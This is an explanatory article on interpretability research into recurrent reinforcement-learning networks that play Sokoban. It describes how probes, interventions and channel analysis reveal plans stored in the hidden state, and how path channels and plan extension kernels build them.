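# Stored computation in recurrent agents: how a network's memory carries its own unfinished plans from one timestep to the next

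## What a recurrent agent can keep in its hidden state

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. At each timestep, it receives one observation of its environment and returns one action. Many such agents run on recurrent neural networks, which pass a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each timestep to the next. Apart from the effects of the agent's actions on the environment, the hidden state is the only way that computation at one timestep can affect what the network does later. It can hold results that the network has already worked out, such as half of a plan, as well as the memory of past observations that people usually associate with it. The best-studied example is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

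A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has in front of it into a choice of action. Without memory, the policy depends on the current observation $x_t$ and nothing else:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t)$$

The same observation always yields the same action probabilities, whatever came before. Whatever the network computed on the way to $a_t$ is gone once the action is out, and if the next observation looks almost the same, the network does almost the same work again. A recurrent policy adds one line:

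$$s_t = g(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state, and $g$ is a function with the same weights at every timestep. Since $g$ also produced $s_{t-1}$, the state at time $t$ can depend on the whole history $x_1, \dots, x_t$. The formula doesn't restrict what $g$ writes into the state. Depending on training, $g$ could copy part of the observation, or store the intermediate result of a long calculation and continue it at the next timestep.

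### Remembered observations and stored computation

Suppose someone playing an adventure game looks into a room and sees a key on the table, and then the door swings shut. The player can't work out from the closed door now on the screen that there is a key behind it, so a player who forgets the key has to open the door again to find it. The memory of the key is a remembered observation, which is information about something seen earlier that the current observation no longer shows.

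Stored computation is a result held in memory that the agent could work out again from the current observation, given enough computation. For example, a chess player may have worked out that if she takes the knight, her opponent must recapture, and started analyzing the position after that. If an interruption makes her forget this, she has lost useful work, but she can redo it in ten minutes because every fact she used is still on the board.

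The difference has nothing to do with how the information got into the state or what it looks like there. Imagine erasing the state, showing the agent the current observation and allowing it unlimited computation. Whatever it can recover was stored computation, and whatever it can't was a remembered observation. (There is a small wrinkle with ties. If two routes are equally good, the board does not determine which one the agent had picked, so a fresh calculation might return the other. It will still return a plan of the same value, and it seems harmless to count the original choice as stored computation.)

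An agent can rebuild a lost plan only if it has enough computation, and a real network has a fixed amount per timestep. For an agent with a tight budget, losing a half-finished plan can do as much damage as losing a fact. So if someone erases an agent's hidden state and the agent then plays worse, they can't tell from the drop alone whether it lost facts or unfinished plans.

The idea that recurrence could serve planning is about as old as recurrent reinforcement learning. In *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments*, Schmidhuber (1990) described agents built from continually running recurrent networks, together with a learned, differentiable model of the environment that also predicted future reward. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the idea in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), the starting point for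 most later work on Sokoban networks. They credited Schmidhuber's 1990 work with the idea that an agent can spread planning over several timesteps. They also cited a 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex as support for the claim that a general recurrent network can learn model-based behaviour, meaning the behaviour expected of an agent that consults a model of its world. They judged that a comprehensive demonstration was still missing.

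Unlike Schmidhuber's agent, the one built by Guez and colleagues has no separate world model to predict what the environment will do next. It is model-free, so training adjusts its policy directly from rewards. Guez and colleagues contrasted it with deep feedforward networks, which they described as "incapable of caching implicit iterative planning steps over time steps". Caching means storing a result to avoid computing it again, and feedforward networks can't do this by construction because they carry nothing from one timestep to the next. Whether a recurrent network learns to use its hidden state this way is an empirical question. Testing it calls for an environment in which the state can't be useful for any other reason.

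### Why a fully observed game isolates stored computation

A game is fully observed if each observation shows everything about the current position, and deterministic if each action has exactly one possible outcome. Write $T(x, a)$ for the position that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in position $x$, and $r(x, a)$ for the reward. The best total reward obtainable from $x$ then satisfies

$$V^*(x) = \max_a \left[\, r(x, a) + \gamma\, V^*(T(x, a)) \,\right]$$

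where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The right-hand side contains the current position and no earlier one. An action that attains the maximum is an optimal action, so some optimal policy needs only the current board. How the boxes got where they are makes no difference.

An agent with unlimited computation per timestep would therefore gain nothing from a hidden state in such a game. If a real agent does gain something, the state must be carrying over work from earlier timesteps, since the board already shows everything about the current position. Determinism also makes a plan worth keeping, because no dice roll or opponent can upset it, so it stays valid for as long as the agent follows it.

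There is one minor exception in practice. Training episodes have a time limit, but the current observation does not show how many timesteps have passed, which could in principle affect the best move close to the limit. This probably has little effect, because the limit is around 120 timesteps and the median solution in the main training set takes 30.

### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban is played on a grid of floor and wall squares. Some floor squares are targets, and there are as many boxes as targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

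Sokoban is difficult because the player can push boxes but cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and if the corner is not a target the level is lost, possibly dozens of moves before the loss becomes apparent. A box against a wall can be pushed along it but never away from it. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose the game for this reason. They wanted to test an agent that *does* have an explicit learned model of its environment, and a Sokoban player who discovers a mistake only after making it may be unable to undo it.

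Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The theorem concerns boards of unlimited size, so it does not strictly apply to the small fixed boards that the networks play on. Four boxes and a player on 64 open squares allow about 38 million arrangements, a finite number but a large one for a network that must answer at once, and the possible arrangements change with each level's walls.

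*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives a better sense of what "enough computation" means here. Staff at FAR.AI, a Californian research organisation, replicated the DeepMind agent and ran A\*, a standard search algorithm that finds shortest solutions, on the levels their network plays. On one processor, a single level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes, even though the first image of the board always contains all the information needed to solve it.

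The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by program and released. Each level has four boxes on a 10×10 grid whose outermost squares are always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play on. The collection has three grades of difficulty. The unfiltered set contains 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, just as the generator produced them. For the medium set, which has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a particular trained network failed to solve in ten attempts. They made the hard set of 3,332 levels the same way with a stronger network.

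The first filtering used a recurrent network that played without memory, because the experimenters reset its hidden state at every timestep. It solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels, so eventually solving most of them does not require stored computation. The medium set is a better place to look for a need for memory, because it consists of levels this network failed. Those levels may not require memory, though, since the network was also small and did little computation per move.

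In the FAR.AI replication, the agent receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every timestep. Guez and colleagues give the same figures, except that they list the timestep penalty as −0.01. This looks like a misprint, because they say they follow the reward scheme of Weber and colleagues, which uses −0.1. The FAR.AI team learned from the DeepMind researchers that some parameter counts in the 2019 paper were typographical errors, but the timestep penalty does not seem to have come up.

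The penalty per timestep determines how much reward an agent loses by delaying, which matters once it has a reason to delay. A level solved in 30 timesteps earns 11 points before discounting at the higher penalty and 13.7 at the lower one. Under either penalty, the agent has a reason to finish quickly, because discounting also reduces later rewards. Both teams used $\gamma = 0.97$, so a reward 30 timesteps away counts for about 40% of its undiscounted value, and delaying the final +10 by one more timestep reduces its value at the start of the level by about 0.12.

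### The DRC(3,3) network

Guez and colleagues called their architecture Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC(D,N), where D is the number of recurrent layers and N is the number of times the network runs through them per timestep. Each run is called a tick. DRC(3,3) did best almost everywhere, and it is the version whose internals later researchers studied. The details below follow the FAR.AI copy, which has about 1.29 million trainable parameters.

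The network receives the board as a 10×10 image with one pixel per square, where the pixel's colour gives the type of tile. An encoder with two convolutional layers turns the three colour values at each square into 32 numbers. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of the grid, so its output at a square depends on that square and its near neighbours, and the output keeps the shape of the board. The encoder therefore produces 32 maps of the level, called channels.

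The encoded board $e_t$ then goes to a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit with an internal store, the cell state $c$, and an output $h$. Multiplicative "gates" control what enters the store, what survives in it and what leaves. A ConvLSTM does the same with maps in place of single numbers. In their later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, set out the equations for one layer at one tick. In a more compact notation, each of the four gates $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$ begins with a weighted sum, which for gate $q$ is

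$$z_q = K_q * e_t + L_q * h_{\text{below}} + M_q * h_{\text{old}} + b_q$$

For layer $d$ at tick $n$, $h_{\text{below}}$ is $h_{d-1}^n$, the output of the layer below at the same tick, and $h_{\text{old}}$ is $h_d^{n-1}$, the layer's own output from the tick before. The filters $K_q$, $L_q$ and $M_q$ and the constant $b_q$ come out of training, and each layer has its own set. From the four sums the layer computes its gates, then its new cell state and its new output:

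$$
\begin{aligned}
i &= \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)\\
c_{\text{new}} &= f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j\\
h_{\text{new}} &= o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})
\end{aligned}
$$

The star stands for convolution with a 3×3 filter and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to the range from −1 to 1. The new content is $i$, $j$ sets how much of it is added to the cell state, $f$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, and $o$ scales the output. In most LSTMs, including DeepMind's original, $o$ runs from 0 to 1. FAR.AI's version uses $\tanh$ instead, so $o$ can also be negative and flip the sign of the output.

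The encoded board goes in afresh at every layer and every tick. The old output and the old cell state come from the tick before. At the first tick of a timestep there is no tick before, so the network uses the values from the third and last tick of the *previous timestep*:

$$h_d^0(t) = h_d^3(t-1), \qquad c_d^0(t) = c_d^3(t-1)$$

The network carries information from one timestep to the next only in its hidden state, $s_t$ in the general formula, which consists of $h$ and $c$ for the three layers. The hidden state has 192 numbers for each square of the board, or 19,200 in total, compared with 300 in the observation.

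Two further connections complete the core. Layer 1 has no layer below it, so it receives the output of layer 3 from the previous tick, $h_0^n = h_3^{n-1}$, which DeepMind's team called the top-down connection. The second connection, pool-and-inject, speeds up the movement of information across the board, since a 3×3 filter moves it only one square at a time and the board is ten squares wide. The network takes the mean and the maximum of each channel over the whole board, forms weighted combinations of them and feeds these to every square at the next tick. Information from one corner can then reach the opposite corner, but only as part of this summary of the whole board.

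The top-down connection does more for the depth of the computation than one might expect. Without it, the longest chain of layers from the board to the final output would go up through the stack once and forward through the ticks, for instance layers 1, 2 and 3 at the first tick and then layer 3 twice more: five steps. With it, layer 3 at the first tick feeds layer 1 at the second, and the chain runs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. The network has nine sequential layers per timestep. Writing $F$ for one tick,

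$$s_t = F\big(F\big(F(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t\big), e_t\big)$$

The agent has to move after those nine layers, but $s_t$ is also the input to the next nine. Two timesteps therefore give a chain of eighteen layers, and ten give a chain of ninety, provided that what the network wrote early on is still useful later. Without pool-and-inject, a signal in the recurrent layers travels at most nine squares per timestep. A box's path around a few walls can easily be longer than that, so a network that traced it square by square could not finish within one timestep.

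To choose a move, the network takes the output $h$ of layer 3 after the last tick, flattens it into a list and passes it through a layer of 256 units. One branch then gives a probability for each of the four moves (the policy), and another estimates the reward still to come (the value). The rest of the hidden state affects moves only through this output, at the current timestep or later ones.

Training ran for two billion timesteps using IMPALA, a standard method that improves the policy and the value estimate together. The objective has no term for plans. But in the DeepMind set-up, the training signal runs backwards through 20 timesteps at a time, so it can change what the network stores in its state based on how its moves turn out up to 20 timesteps later. The finished FAR.AI network solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones.

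A third group, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), trained its own DRC(3,3) network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, but used 8×8 boards and 250 million timesteps. This network receives each board as a symbolic description with seven numbers per square. The two groups' results therefore come from different trained networks with the same design.

### Probes, interventions and ablations

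To find out what the state contains, researchers train probes. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that tries to predict a chosen feature from some of the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). Bush and colleagues feed a probe the 32 cell-state values of one layer at one square and train it to choose among five answers, such as "up" or "never". They deliberately keep the probe small, at 160 parameters. This is especially necessary when studying stored computation, because a plan follows from the board. A sufficiently powerful probe could work out a plan from any copy of the board, so its success wouldn't be evidence that the network had planned. As a further check, they train a second probe on the raw observation. If the first probe does much better than the second, the network has done the computation that the probe would otherwise have had to do.

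A good probe shows that information is present in the state, but the network might still make no use of it. To test for use, one makes an intervention, a deliberate edit of the activations, and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose a linear probe with weights $p$ reads "push this box up" from activations $h$ whenever the product $h \cdot p$ is large. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest edit that lifts the product to a chosen level $\alpha$,

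$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

and then see whether the box goes up. If $\alpha$ is too low nothing happens, and if it is too high the agent starts to move at random, so the strength takes some tuning.

An ablation removes or neutralises a part of the network, and the resulting loss of performance measures how much the network depended on that part. Setting activations to zero or to their average is a crude method, because it may give the network values unlike any it met in training, and performance may collapse for that reason alone. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues use a gentler procedure on individual channels of the hidden state. They set to zero the value that a channel carries over, then recompute the channel from the observation and the channels they left alone. The channel loses what it had stored but keeps whatever the network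 can work out afresh within the timestep. In a game where the board shows everything, this is close to a telephone call that makes a chess player forget a plan and work it out again from the board.

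## The plan that can be read from the hidden state

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and they call a plan *causally represented* when a simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, can both read it and change it. To read it, the model takes the network's state $z_t$ at the current timestep and a possible later position $s_k$, and it has to give roughly the action that the agent will take there:

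$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{on average over } k > t$$

To show that the plan affects what the agent does, researchers edit $z_t$ so that $m$ reads a different action from it, and the formula must still hold afterwards. If $m$ reads "push this box left" from the edited state, the agent must push the box left.

The position $s_k$ makes this definition easier to satisfy, because we only need to be able to read from the state which way a box will move from each square it reaches, not an ordered list of actions. The definition also doesn't specify how the network forms the plan. Generating several plans and picking the best one is search, which Taufeeque and colleagues treat as a separate claim.

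### Two arrows for every square

Bush and colleagues looked for two variables for each square. *Agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square, and *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable is up, down, left or right, or never if the agent won't do this before the episode ends. The experimenters can fill in the correct values only after the episode, by looking at what the agent did.

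They ran their agent for 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels, recorded the cell state after the last tick of each timestep, and trained separate probes for the three layers. The 1×1 probes read only the square in question. The 3×3 probes also read the eight squares around it, so each has 1,440 parameters. The baseline probes used the same two sizes but read the raw observation.

On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe could score high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's "up" predictions that are right with the share of true "up" squares that it finds. The macro F1 is the plain average over the five values, so "never" counts no more than "up". Averaging their scores for the separate values gives the following:

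| Macro F1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1×1 baseline is very easy to beat because it receives only the square's tile type, which doesn't indicate a direction. The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison, but it still performs far worse than the cell-state probes. Adding the neighbouring squares improves the baseline a lot but the probes much less, which suggests that the network stores the arrow for a square at that square, as Bush and colleagues had guessed.

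Even a 3×3 patch covers only a small part of the board, though, while the activations at one square can draw on most of it after nine layers. The gap shows that information about distant walls and targets has reached the square in a form that a linear model can read. Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the network would have helped show how much of this comes from the architecture alone.

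The decoded arrows, drawn on the board, mostly join into paths from boxes to targets. The box arrows contain far fewer errors than the agent arrows, whose errors tend to occur where the agent walks without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the pushes and then fills in the walking where needed.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one type, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In the other, it can push a particular box to a target by either route. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by reflection and rotation, for 200 levels per type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

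The edit adds $w_k$, the probe's weight vector for a chosen value, to the cell state at a square. The experimenters added the "never" vector along the short route at every timestep. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the correct direction until the agent had taken that step or made that push. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

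| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent route, random probe | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box route, random probe | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The box-route result at layer 3 is probably stronger evidence than the agent-route result, even though the agent-route numbers are higher. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over five probes. For the agent route, the random vectors' mean of 27.8 with a standard deviation of 37.9 is only possible if at least one of the five sent the agent the long way in more than 60% of levels. So it can't be very hard to divert the agent from the short route, and some of the trained vectors' 98.8% may come from that kind of disruption. At layer 3, random vectors almost never rerouted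 a box, while the trained ones did so four times out of five.

Dropping the "never" vectors and keeping only the arrow at the start of the long route lowered the success rate for both types of level, but much more for agent routes. Based on this, Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans agent routes largely by avoiding squares, and plans box routes in some other way.

The experimenters also tried edits that help the agent. In another 200 levels, a box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once. Adding a single arrow, such as one that has the agent step into the corridor later on, let it solve many of them, at least when the edit was made in a suitable layer and at a suitable strength. Disruption doesn't easily explain this,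 since a disrupted agent shouldn't start solving levels it otherwise always fails.

### Reading and editing plans on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained and tested similar probes on the hard Boxoban set, a harder test than handmade levels with two clean routes. They adapted the probe layout from Bush and colleagues. Each probe read both $h$ and $c$ from all three layers, 192 numbers per square. They left out the first five timesteps of each episode because the plan is still forming then. The box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the agent-direction probe, which predicts the direction in which the agent will leave a square, reached 72.3%.

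The box probe also predicted over 90% of the agent's box moves 50 timesteps in advance. This is compatible with its lower F1, which is also reduced by predictions of pushes that never happen.

High F1 does not by itself show that the network carried the plan over from earlier timesteps. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a feedforward network, and a box-direction probe on its activations reached 84.5% on medium levels. The ResNet has no memory between timesteps, so it computes its plan from scratch at each one. The DRC network can store its plan, but finding out how much it relies on the stored copy requires ablations.

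To change a push on a hard level, they used a different edit from Bush and colleagues, the minimal one described earlier. The difference shows up in what each does to the score that the probe reads:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{adding the vector:}\quad & (h + p)\cdot p = h \cdot p + \lVert p \rVert^2\\
\text{minimal edit:}\quad & h' \cdot p = \max(\alpha,\ h \cdot p)
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the vector raises the score by a fixed amount, whatever its starting value. If the state strongly favours another direction, that amount may not be enough, and if the score was already high, the edit pushes the activations further from normal for no benefit. The minimal edit brings the score to exactly the chosen level $\alpha$. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the four competing values to zero, so that a leftover "left" doesn't interfere with "up". They report that they needed this precision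 to see causal effects on hard levels at all. It also let them alter any push in a plan, whereas Bush and colleagues had intervened at one key fork.

At $\alpha = 30$, the best strength found, the box probe changed the push as intended in 49.3% of about 24,000 attempts. Many of the failures were pushes that would have stranded the box, for instance against a wall it later had to leave. A best-case score allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious deadlock. By that measure, the box probe succeeded in 82.5% of about 8,000 cases.

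The best-case score is lenient, because three independent tries at 49.3% each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The rise from 49% to 82% is therefore no evidence that deadlocks explain the failures. The average better measures how reliably an edit can dictate a particular push, and about half is still high for an edit that conflicts with the rest of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the box's current square, so the arrows on all the other squares still belonged to the old route.

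Their agent-direction probe did much worse, at 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case. But on a toy level with two equally good walking routes, the same probe could control which one the agent took. Agent arrows seem to matter mainly where the box plan doesn't determine the agent's route. In another toy level, which was nearly empty, they used the box probe to steer a box along a detour for four timesteps. When they stopped on the fifth, the network dropped the rest of the detour for a shorter path. One would expect this of stored computation, because the board still contained everything needed to work out a better plan.

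Box arrows leave out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and how it will walk from one to the next, so they are not quite a complete plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which box the agent will move next. The probe reached an F1 of 74.2%, but edits based on it changed the agent's choice only 5.5% of the time on average.

### Path channels

The 2024 paper already suggested that probes might be more complex than necessary. The single channel that best predicted the agent would go right next was in the last layer and had an F1 of 91.7%, compared with 92.2% for a linear probe with access to many channels. For "left", the scores were 85.1% and 85.0%.

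In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues went through all 96 channels of $h$ by hand, 32 in each layer, and tried to put a label on each. Most of them turned out to be readable without any probe:

| Group | Channels | Where the channel is active |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one given direction |
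| Combined path | 29 | As above, for two or more directions mixed together |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's own square, if its next move is in the given direction |
| Pooled next action | 4 | Every square, if the next move is in the given direction |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the team could make out |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels make up the 59 *path channels*, which together hold the agent's whole route. The other 37 mostly hold information about the present or the next move. The pooled channels come last, and the output layers read the action from them.

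A small level makes the labels concrete. Write (2,4) for the square in row 2 and column 4, counting from the top left. A box stands at (2,4), its target is at (4,6), and the agent stands directly above the box at (1,4). The floor is otherwise open. Suppose the agent is going to push the box down twice and then right twice. After the second push the box is at (4,4) and the agent is above it at (3,4). To push right, the agent has to get to the box's left side, so it steps left to (3,3) and down to (4,3), and two pushes from there finish the job. In an idealised network with one channel per direction, the state before the first move would look like this:

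| Channel | Active squares |
|---|---|
| Box down | (2,4), (3,4) |
| Box right | (4,4), (4,5) |
| Agent down | (1,4), (2,4), (3,3) |
| Agent left | (3,4) |
| Agent right | (4,3), (4,4) |
| Grid next action, down | (1,4) |
| Pooled next action, down | all squares |

All the other movement channels are inactive. So is every box channel at the target, since the agent will not push the box off it. Following the active squares from the box gives the order of the four pushes: down from (2,4), down from (3,4), right from (4,4), right from (4,5). The two box rows do not give this order themselves.

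The real network has six box-down channels where the example has one, and three box-up channels. In many channels the pattern is shifted by a square or two, so the team had to work out an offset for each one to line it up with the board. Some channels mark a planned move with a strongly negative value. Having several copies of a channel in different layers probably speeds up planning, because a path can then grow by several squares per timestep.

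### Short-term and long-term channels

Suppose the same level has a second box at (3,2) with a target at (3,5). After dealing with the first box, the agent will have to push this one right from (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4). But the first box also leaves (3,4), going down, so that square needs two arrows for two different times.

Seven of the network's 20 box-movement channels are long-term channels, which predict moves about 10 to 50 timesteps ahead. The rest are short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10. In the example, the agent pushes the first box down off (3,4) on move 2 and delivers it on move 6. It then takes five moves to walk round to (3,1) and makes three pushes, so the push to the right off (3,4) comes on move 14. Before the agent starts, a short-term box-down channel and a long-term box-right channel should therefore both be active at (3,4).

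To check this pattern, Taufeeque and colleagues averaged activations over many cases in which two boxes left the same square in different directions. The long-term channel for the later push was active well before the first push. The matching short-term channel became active only after the first push, once the square was free. A probe for box push direction would miss the later push, because Bush and colleagues defined the label by the *next* push off a square. The hidden state can therefore hold more of the plan than Bush and colleagues' decoded maps show.

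### Editing channels, and what probes pick up

If the labels are right, editing the labelled channels should change the agent's moves without the need to train a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 10,000 timesteps by trying to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Edits to the pooled next-action channels worked 99.7% of the time, and edits to the grid next-action channels worked 98.9% of the time. These scores confirm the labels but are little evidence of planning, because the channels hold only the move the network is about to make.

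Edits to the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, edits to the agent-movement channels 53.2%, and edits to both groups together 88.1%. The team attributes the 53.2% figure to timesteps on which the agent was pushing a box, which the test did not filter out. The agent-movement channels have no causal role at those timesteps.

For comparison, they list the best-case scores of the 2024 probes, 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent, and conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". They attribute this to probes giving weight to path channels as well as to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time. A probe is trained to predict, and a channel that follows the plan without influencing it can improve its predictions.

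When such a probe guides an edit, part of the edit goes to waste. The minimal edit moves the activations in proportion to the probe's weights. Split the weights into those on path channels, $p_{\text{path}}$, and the rest, $p_{\text{rest}}$. The path channels then account for only this share of the change in the probe's score:

$$\frac{\lVert p_{\text{path}} \rVert^2}{\lVert p_{\text{path}} \rVert^2 + \lVert p_{\text{rest}} \rVert^2}$$

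If a probe relies equally on one path channel and one channel that merely correlates with it, the path channel supplies half the change in the probe's output. Raising $\alpha$ can compensate, but it also drives the other channel to values that never occurred in training.

The argument is plausible, and the agent scores fit it, with 53.2% for channels against 20.7% for the probe. The box scores barely do, because the error ranges overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 for channels and 82.5 ± 2.5 for the probe). "Not causal" is also a strong phrase for a box probe that can redirect the agent four times out of five in the best case. Refitting the probe on path channels alone and repeating the edits would be a more direct test, since it would exclude the other channels without changing the method. The path channels are clearly convenient to study, because each one is a map of the board with its own weights, so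 one can trace what feeds into it.

### How far the labels reach

All the hand labels and channel scores come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic method to label channels in four other networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights. The method labels a channel if it predicts moves in one direction well enough. It found 28 to 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each network, including both short-term and long-term ones. This kind of training therefore seems to produce the same general design consistently.

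However, the automatic labels are rougher than the manual ones. Checked against the manual labels on the main network, the method reached an F1 of 73.7% for box and agent channels, and it identified 31 box-movement channels where the team had identified 20. The replication also covers only DRC(3,3) networks that play Sokoban.

Some of the 21 channels without a label may also carry information about what the agent is going to do, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe this group as not very useful. To check the labels, the team tried to predict each channel's activity with a linear regression, once from what is visible on the board and once with the agent's future moves added. Adding future moves raised the average correlation from 21% to 66% for the box-movement channels and from 16% to 40% for the unlabelled ones.

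The labels also don't account for the order in which the agent pushes the boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another, and then comes back to the first, which can save walking. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find out how the network times these switches.

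## How the stored plan is built, corrected and used up

With the path channels labelled, the next question is how the arrows get onto the right squares. Bush and colleagues had watched this through their box probe. As a plan formed, several pieces of path grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and then joined up. In one example, the network first laid out an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target.

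*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a version of the path-channel paper under another title, explains these pictures from the weights of the FAR.AI network. 3×3 filters, or kernels, connect the path channels, so one can see from a kernel which arrow produces which other arrow on a neighbouring square.

### The first pieces of a path

The encoder consists of two convolutions, $E_1$ and $E_2$, with no nonlinearity. They therefore merge with the filter $K_q$ that feeds the encoded board into gate $q$:

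$$K_q * e_t = (K_q * E_2 * E_1) * x_t + \text{constant}$$

Two 4×4 filters and one 3×3 filter combine into a single 9×9 filter that maps the board's colours directly to the gate. The combination is exact except near the edges. The combined filter covers about four squares in each direction, so the network can draw short pieces of path before any recurrent computation.

For a box-movement channel, the merged filter activates squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction and squares leading up to a target in that same direction. In the previous section's level, the box is at (2,4) and its target is at (4,6), with open floor around them. In an idealised network, the box activates the box-down channel at (2,4) and (3,4), and the target activates it at (2,6) and (3,6). The box activates the box-right channel at (2,4) and (2,5), and the target activates it at (4,4) and (4,5). The board now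 holds two complete routes, down then right and right then down, along with some arrows that belong to neither route. On most levels, the box and the target are too far apart for this, or there is a wall between them, so the network has to extend the partial routes.

### Extending a path and stopping it

Suppose that a box leaves square $s$ in direction $a$. It arrives at the next square, $s+a$, and from there the agent could push it in any direction $b$. The box must also have come from somewhere, unless it started at $s$. If it arrived by a push in direction $b$, it came from $s-b$. An arrow $a$ at $s$ therefore suggests an arrow $b$ at $s+a$, which extends the path forward, and an arrow $b$ at $s-b$, which extends it backward. Writing $A_a(p)$ for the activation of channel $a$ at square $p$, the idealised contribution to channel $b$ at that square is

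$$w_{ab}\,A_a(p-a) + w'_{ab}\,A_a(p+b)$$

The first term extends the plan forward and the second extends it backward. When $b$ equals $a$, the path continues straight, and Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernel a linear plan extension kernel. When $b$ differs from $a$, the path turns, and they call it a turn plan extension kernel. In the example, a box-down arrow at (3,4) supports box-down arrows at (2,4) and (4,4). It also supports a box-right arrow at (4,4), for a box that goes down and then right, and one at (3,3), for a box that came from the left.

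The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path usually runs straight and turns only when something stops it. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted each of the kernels that connect one box-down channel to another, many showed the formula's ideal pattern, but most did not.

They call these kernels a transition model, the usual name for the part of a planning program that represents what each action does to the world. This model is narrow because the network extends each box's path separately, and a 3×3 kernel can't check whether the agent will be able to walk round to the side from which it has to push. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target, as one would expect if nothing reliably coordinates the separate paths. The kernels also don't seem to explain the whole process. Paths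 tend to grow towards boxes and targets that are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart, and the team has not found out why.

Without something to stop them, the kernels would extend a path indefinitely. For example, if a box is in column 2 of a row, its target is in column 5, and columns 2, 3 and 4 hold box-right arrows, the forward kernel adds an arrow on the target and the backward kernel adds one to the left of the box. The encoder and the channels that mark targets roughly cancel both additions by making negative contributions to the path channel at those squares. Walls stop a path in the same way.

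### Two equally good routes, tick by tick

The paths now have to compete, because a box can't go down and right at once. At each square, the short-term path channel for each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the channels for the other directions. The gates' sigmoid function then turns a moderate lead into a close to all-or-nothing difference. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so an arrow for a much later push can survive at a square where another direction is about to win.

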